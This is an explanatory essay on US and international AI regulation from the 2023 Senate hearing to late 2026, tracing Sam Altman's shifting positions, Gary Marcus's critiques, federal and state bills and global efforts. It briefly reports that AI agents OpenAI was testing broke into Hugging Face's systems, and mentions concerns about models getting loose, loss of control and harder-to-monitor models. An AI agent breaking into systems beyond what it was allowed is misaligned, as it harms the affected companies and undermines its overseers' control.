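The 2023 transcript supports a defense of Altman. He told Hirono that the licensing scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today". He meant it for the approach to artificial general intelligence, which he said might take a long time. By this account he never wanted a license for GPT-4 or anything like it, so he didn't reverse his position by opposing one for current products.

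This works reasonably well for 2023 and 2024 but poorly after that. When Ossoff asked which capabilities should make a model subject to licensing, Altman had named influencing what people believe or do and helping to create novel biological agents. In July 2025 OpenAI released an agent for ChatGPT with the safeguards it reserves for models of "high" biological capability. It said it had no definite proof that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm, but was taking precautions. Within about two months of calling prior approval disastrous, Altman's company was treating one of its products as though it might have met a threshold he had suggested for licensing. By June 2026 he was asking Congress to hire experts in biological weapons, while opposing any power for the government to act on what they found.

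### The turn of September 2026

OpenAI's public position began to shift again that summer. In July, Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that state laws were building toward a national standard. On 29 July, Altman told reporters in Washington that he supported federal legislation, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that in August the company asked California to add requirements to SB 53, the transparency law the state had adopted the year before.

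On 9 September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation". The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists the details, including common protocols for independent assessment, reports of serious incidents, and compulsory evaluations of a model's alignment before deployment. OpenAI also backed four California bills. Two of them would set up independent safety assessments and standards for auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. These positions were much closer to Altman's 2023 testimony than anything OpenAI had supported in between, and on audits they nearly matched it.

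Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) treated the announcement as a reversal, but Altman may not have changed his position on federal approval. Congress could require developers to run certain tests and hold back any model that fails, without letting an official refuse a release. Altman could support that in September and still oppose federal sign-off, as he had in June. But if a regulator decided whether a model had passed, the September proposal would amount to much of what he had asked Congress to reject in June.

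A few days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a law. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow down AI*, reported that the company now wrote "explicit safety cases" before training runs that it expected to increase capability significantly. In 2023 Altman had told Hawley that the priority should be audits and safety standards a model had to meet before training, not a six-month pause, so OpenAI was doing something he had recommended. But a safety case in Marcus's sense needs outside scientists to judge it, so a developer that judges its own does not meet his standard.

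Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, described OpenAI as the most supportive of those involved in the Senate Commerce Committee talks, while Democrats, AI safety groups and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic feared the talks would let the industry police itself. IAPP reported that OpenAI was lobbying publicly and privately for a national framework.

Altman did not go back to answer Hawley's questions. On 30 September Hawley chaired a hearing on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation to testify (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Altman may have had good reason to decline, since a group had sued OpenAI over the break-in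 the day before. But he had told Kennedy in 2023 that regulators should test whether a model could get loose, and few people were better placed to help Hawley work out who should pay when one causes damage.

In October, Altman told Politico that the world should accept some harm from AI for the sake of its benefits, and that OpenAI and Anthropic still differed on regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). He made an exception for catastrophic risks (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*). He had already expressed this view to the Senate, where he said in his opening statement that the benefits of OpenAI's tools vastly outweighed the risks, and asked for licensing only for the most dangerous systems.

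### Did he mean it?

Marcus vouched for Altman's sincerity at the hearing. In the essay, he asked whether Altman had meant any of what he said in 2023, and answered, "I believed him at the time, but I probably shouldn't have." He thought Altman was exceptionally good at reading a room and telling people what they wanted to hear.

OpenAI's September proposals did not persuade Marcus. A week after Lehane's announcement, he wrote in *Sam Altman says trust me* (Marcus, 2026) that he had "zero confidence" that Altman would do the right thing for humanity. He cited OpenAI's release that month of GPT-6 Astra, which he said was harder to monitor than its predecessor and therefore probably less safe. He compared letting AI companies make such decisions to letting cigarette companies make their own safety decisions. He also recalled Altman answering "You shouldn't" when a Bloomberg reporter asked him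 in an old interview why people should trust him.

A less personal explanation is that Altman follows the political mood and his company's interest. The dates fit fairly well. Altman asked for a license when senators of both parties wanted to regulate, called approval disastrous when the administration and Cruz were hostile to it, and returned to supporting mandatory rules after the Hugging Face break-in. The political mood alone cannot explain why OpenAI opposed SB 1047 while California's legislature was passing it. The company's interest can, because a state law would have bound OpenAI at once, while a federal one was hypothetical.

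Self-interest may also have played a part in the return. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and uniform national rules would make a company's obligations easier for investors to predict and would also bind its competitors. Mandatory tests can benefit OpenAI and still be good policy, so this is no reason for Congress to reject them.

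OpenAI consistently preferred one national standard to many state ones, but Altman changed his position on government approval. Marcus's suspicion is reasonable, but the public record cannot show whether Altman was insincere in 2023 or sincerely held a view that he later gave up under commercial pressure. Altman's own explanation, that he had come to fear overregulation, is compatible with either.

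## What became of the agency, the laws and the international body?

In the 2025 essay, Marcus wrote that "almost none of what was discussed that day has come to fruition." He said the United States had no AI agency and no international governance was working in practice. He also said the federal government was doing "absolutely nothing" about AI-generated misinformation and had no coherent response to scams. He thought AI-fueled discrimination in hiring had probably grown and that the country was no longer well placed to deal with cybercrime. Congress, he wrote, had passed no meaningful regulation and was trying to stop the states from passing any.

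### The 2023 framework

On 8 September 2023, less than four months after the hearing, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a short framework for an AI law that contained much of what Marcus had asked for. It would have required licenses for sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and for models in high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. An independent oversight body would have issued the licenses and audited applicants, under strict conflict-of-interest rules for its staff. Developers would have had to test models before deployment and report harmful incidents. The framework would also have let injured people sue and would have denied AI companies the protection of Section 230.

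The two senators had already put the Section 230 part into a separate bill. That December, Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, preferred to hold closed forums with executives and researchers. In 2024 his bipartisan group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but little came of it, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

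### Biden's executive order

President Biden acted without Congress. His order of 30 October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some power over industry for national defense. Anyone training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations had to tell the government about the training, the model's security and the results of safety tests. The Commerce Department also set up an AI Safety Institute, which tested models by agreement with their developers.

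The institute was the closest Biden came to creating Marcus's agency, but it could not stop a release or order a recall. Its future also depended on the next president, and Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institute survived, and that June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Misinformation, scams and hiring

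Marcus's "absolutely nothing" was too strong. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the existing law on robocalls covers AI-generated voices. A few weeks earlier, robocalls using a fake Biden voice had told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary, and the commission later fined the consultant responsible $6 million. The Federal Trade Commission brought cases against companies that used AI to deceive customers. But both agencies relied on existing laws, and nobody in the federal government had a plan for the mass-produced falsehoods Marcus had described to the Senate.

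The TAKE IT DOWN Act is a bigger exception. It makes publishing intimate images of people without their consent a crime, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. The Senate passed it without opposition in February 2025, the House passed it by 409 to 2 on 28 April, and Trump signed it on 19 May, three days after Marcus published his essay. Marcus overlooked a bill that had already cleared both chambers. Still, the act applies only to the people who post such images and the platforms that carry them. A company can release an image generator without testing it or getting permission, and the act doesn't address political or medical misinformation.

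On hiring, Marcus said only that discrimination was "likely far more rampant", and no national count exists to check this. Existing law does apply. On the day the essay appeared, a federal judge in California let an age-discrimination claim against Workday, which makes hiring software, go forward on behalf of applicants across the country. But a month earlier, Trump had told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that look neutral but disadvantage one group, and claims against hiring software are often of this kind. Christina Montgomery had argued at the hearing that existing regulators could handle such problems, but they can do so only if the president wants them to.

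### Preemption and the states

Marcus called the states "probably our last hope". Two days before he published, a House committee had approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, a form of preemption, in which a federal rule overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. The House passed the ban on 22 May 2025 in a budget bill that passed by one vote.

The Senate then removed it by 99 to 1 on 1 July. Marsha Blackburn proposed the amendment. She had questioned Altman about musicians in 2023, and her state, Tennessee, had a law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. Marcus had described Republicans as far more resistant to AI regulation than before, which was true of their leaders, but nearly every Republican senator voted to let states keep regulating AI.

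Supporters of preemption failed again late in 2025, when they tried to attach it to the annual defense bill. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The order could not cancel state laws by itself, so the administration still needed judges or Congress to override them.

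The next proposals offered something in exchange. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft in June 2026 that would suspend state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The suspension covered laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), so many laws on AI use would presumably stay in place. A Senate draft in September went further on both federal regulation and the override of state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws. For somebody with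 Marcus's views, this might have been a good bargain if the federal power was real and the government used it.

By then the states had a good deal to lose:

| State law | Signed | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | May 2024 | Care to prevent discrimination by AI in hiring, lending and similar decisions; the legislature later delayed its start to June 2026 |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | Large developers publish their safety plans and report critical incidents |
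| California SB 243 | October 2025 | Companion chatbots must have a procedure for users who mention suicide, including referral to crisis services |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Large developers keep safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours |

The second California law addresses one of Marcus's examples from 2023, the chatbot that never referred a suicidal user to human help. Many states also passed laws on election deepfakes, though a federal judge struck down two of California's in August 2025, one of them because it conflicted with Section 230. The four laws in the table rely mostly on disclosure and on penalties after the fact, and none requires a developer to get state approval before releasing a model.

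### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the federal government blocked a release, though not under an AI safety law. Trump's order on voluntary testing, signed early that month, gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* questioned whether the order would work, since companies could not tell what they would gain by volunteering.

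On 12 June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. PYMNTS reported in *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) that by the end of June some in the industry were yearning for Biden-style regulation.

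The administration later began choosing who could use new models, a decision companies had previously made themselves, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a July CNBC report. However, a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases. The White House also launched a clearinghouse with private companies for cyber vulnerabilities, which partly addresses Marcus's complaint about cybercrime.

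In August officials described the testing framework to company executives. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that it covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability and exempts American open-weight models, which anybody can download. Executives told him that skipping the voluntary test would be risky, which is plausible given what had happened to Anthropic. In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had still not published the framework, and Conner noted that it was unclear which models it covered or who had access to it.

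Marcus had asked for review before release and a power of recall, and for 19 days in June the government exercised something like that recall power. But he wanted an agency with a mandate from Congress. Congress wrote the export-control law to keep technology away from foreign adversaries, and the law exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency actions. It is poorly suited to the harms at the center of his testimony, such as a chatbot giving an American teenager dangerous advice, because they don't involve exports.

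The secrecy is a worse problem. Marcus wanted independent scientists to judge a safety case. Under an unpublished framework, outsiders cannot tell what standard a model failed or whether officials treated two companies alike. The Cato Institute feared that an "FDA for AI" would punish companies the government disliked, and that fear applies more to this framework than to the agency Marcus described. The exemption for open-weight models also leaves out the systems that nobody can recall after release.

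### The bills of September 2026

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy. Developers could not deploy an advanced system unless they took part, and violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The program would look for dangers including loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition and labor markets, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The bill would not create an independent licensing body like the one the two senators proposed in 2023, but the department would develop a plan for permanent federal oversight.

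In September 2026, after the OpenAI break-in and public warnings from employees of the AI companies, the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter that Solender (2026) obtained for *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Marcus supported them, calling their framework "far more serious and sensible" than a rival proposal from Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent. However, he linked to the 2023 document, which was broader than the bill awaiting a vote.

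They did not get their vote before the election. House Speaker Mike Johnson had indicated that the House would not act on AI before its recess, and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Senators of both parties did not expect their bills to advance, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Kennedy, who had asked Marcus for his three reforms in 2023, now wanted developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems. On 29 September Mark Warner of Virginia asked the Senate to pass his own AI safety bill by unanimous consent, but Cruz again objected, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. The separate bipartisan talks had also stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

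The Hawley–Blumenthal bill had not become law by early December, and it will expire with this Congress in January unless both chambers pass it first. If it expires, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thought Democratic control could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. The bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

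### The Sanders–Casar bill

Marcus opposes the proposal that comes closest to the "Cabinet-level organization" he described to Dick Durbin. Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, want to ban artificial superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

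On 3 September, the day the sponsors announced the bill, Marcus (2026) argued in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that it went too far. He could accept a temporary pause, even one of several years, but he thought a permanent ban by the United States alone would guarantee that the country fell behind. He also doubted that anyone could measure "superhuman" ability well enough to write it into law, and he worried that an authoritarian government would exploit the vagueness. He thought the bill focused too much on hypothetical dangers and too little on present ones.

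He still wanted an agency, "as I myself told the U.S. Senate in 2023". For a better model, he quoted Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 pause letter. Aguirre would allow more capable and autonomous systems only if their developers could show "a capable independent authority" that they had the systems under sufficient control. This is close to the 2023 safety case, but it would cover development as well as deployment.

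### The international body

Governments have held many meetings on AI since 2023, and none has produced the body Marcus proposed.

| Effort | Binding rules? | Inspection? | Pooled research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, 2023–2026 | No | No | A shared scientific report, but no joint laboratory |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | No | No | Reviews of existing research |
| Council of Europe treaty, 2024 | Yes, for countries that ratify it | No | No |
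| EU AI Act | Yes, for companies selling in the EU | Yes | No |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | No | Outside testing "where appropriate" | No |
| US–China talks, 2026 | None published | No | No |

The summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risks. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025, and the New Delhi summit a year later produced another voluntary text. The most useful result has been the international scientific report on AI safety led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It gives governments a common account of the evidence, as Marcus and Reuel had hoped an international agency would, but its contributors do not build safer systems together.

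In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and a regular dialogue among governments, neither of which can make rules. According to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres went further on 23 November 2026, asking countries to agree within a year on a global framework backed by independent oversight. This is only a request so far, and the governments that would have to accept the oversight include the two with the most advanced AI industries.

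Neither of those governments joined the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but The Next Web reported that the text had no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China dealt with each other directly, and in September they announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but Voice of America could not find it in any written statement. Lindsey Graham had told Altman in 2023 that no world body would work without China, so the talks matter, but a spoken understanding gives neither side a way to check on the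 other.

The European Union has gone furthest. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and, if necessary, order a company to withdraw or recall one. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to dangers. This puts most of what Marcus asked Congress for into law, except approval before release. The Commission is still a regional regulator, and it cannot inspect a laboratory in California or Beijing that keeps its model out of Europe.

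### Marcus in autumn 2026, and the case for restraint

On 29 September Trump met AI executives at the White House and announced that they had signed a commitment to safety values, which he called "morally binding". The same day Marcus told an interviewer that self-regulation was "not enough" (PBS News, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026). A week later he predicted that AI would cost lives and said that letting companies police themselves left infrastructure vulnerable (Moriarty, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, 2026). Earlier in September, though, he had dismissed as speculation Sanders's claim that AI was probably more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He expected criminals to use AI against poorly protected systems and doubted that it would ever attack people on its own.

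Those who think Washington was right to hold back usually cite competition with China first. At Hawley's hearing on AI agents, Joni Ernst of Iowa said the country must keep innovating and not fall behind, and Rick Scott of Florida argued much the same. Johnson warned against smothering American innovation. Writing for the Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) did not oppose all legislation. He thought the threat of a veto could push the new Congress toward light federal rules that deal with the main concerns.

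The 2023 framework gives critics of regulation a better argument than China does. It named GPT-4 as a model that should need a license, and within three years companies were offering stronger models as free downloads. Under a law based on that example, regulators could have spent their time on systems that had become ordinary. Congress could have avoided this by letting the agency update its thresholds, though the critics doubt that agencies ever give up authority.

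The argument about China is weaker against Marcus than against Sanders, because Marcus's 2023 plan did not restrict research and allowed early releases to millions of people. The plan would still have cost companies some of the revenue that pays for research. But the administration that made the argument about China also took two of the country's best models off the market in June 2026, with no public standard for other developers to follow.
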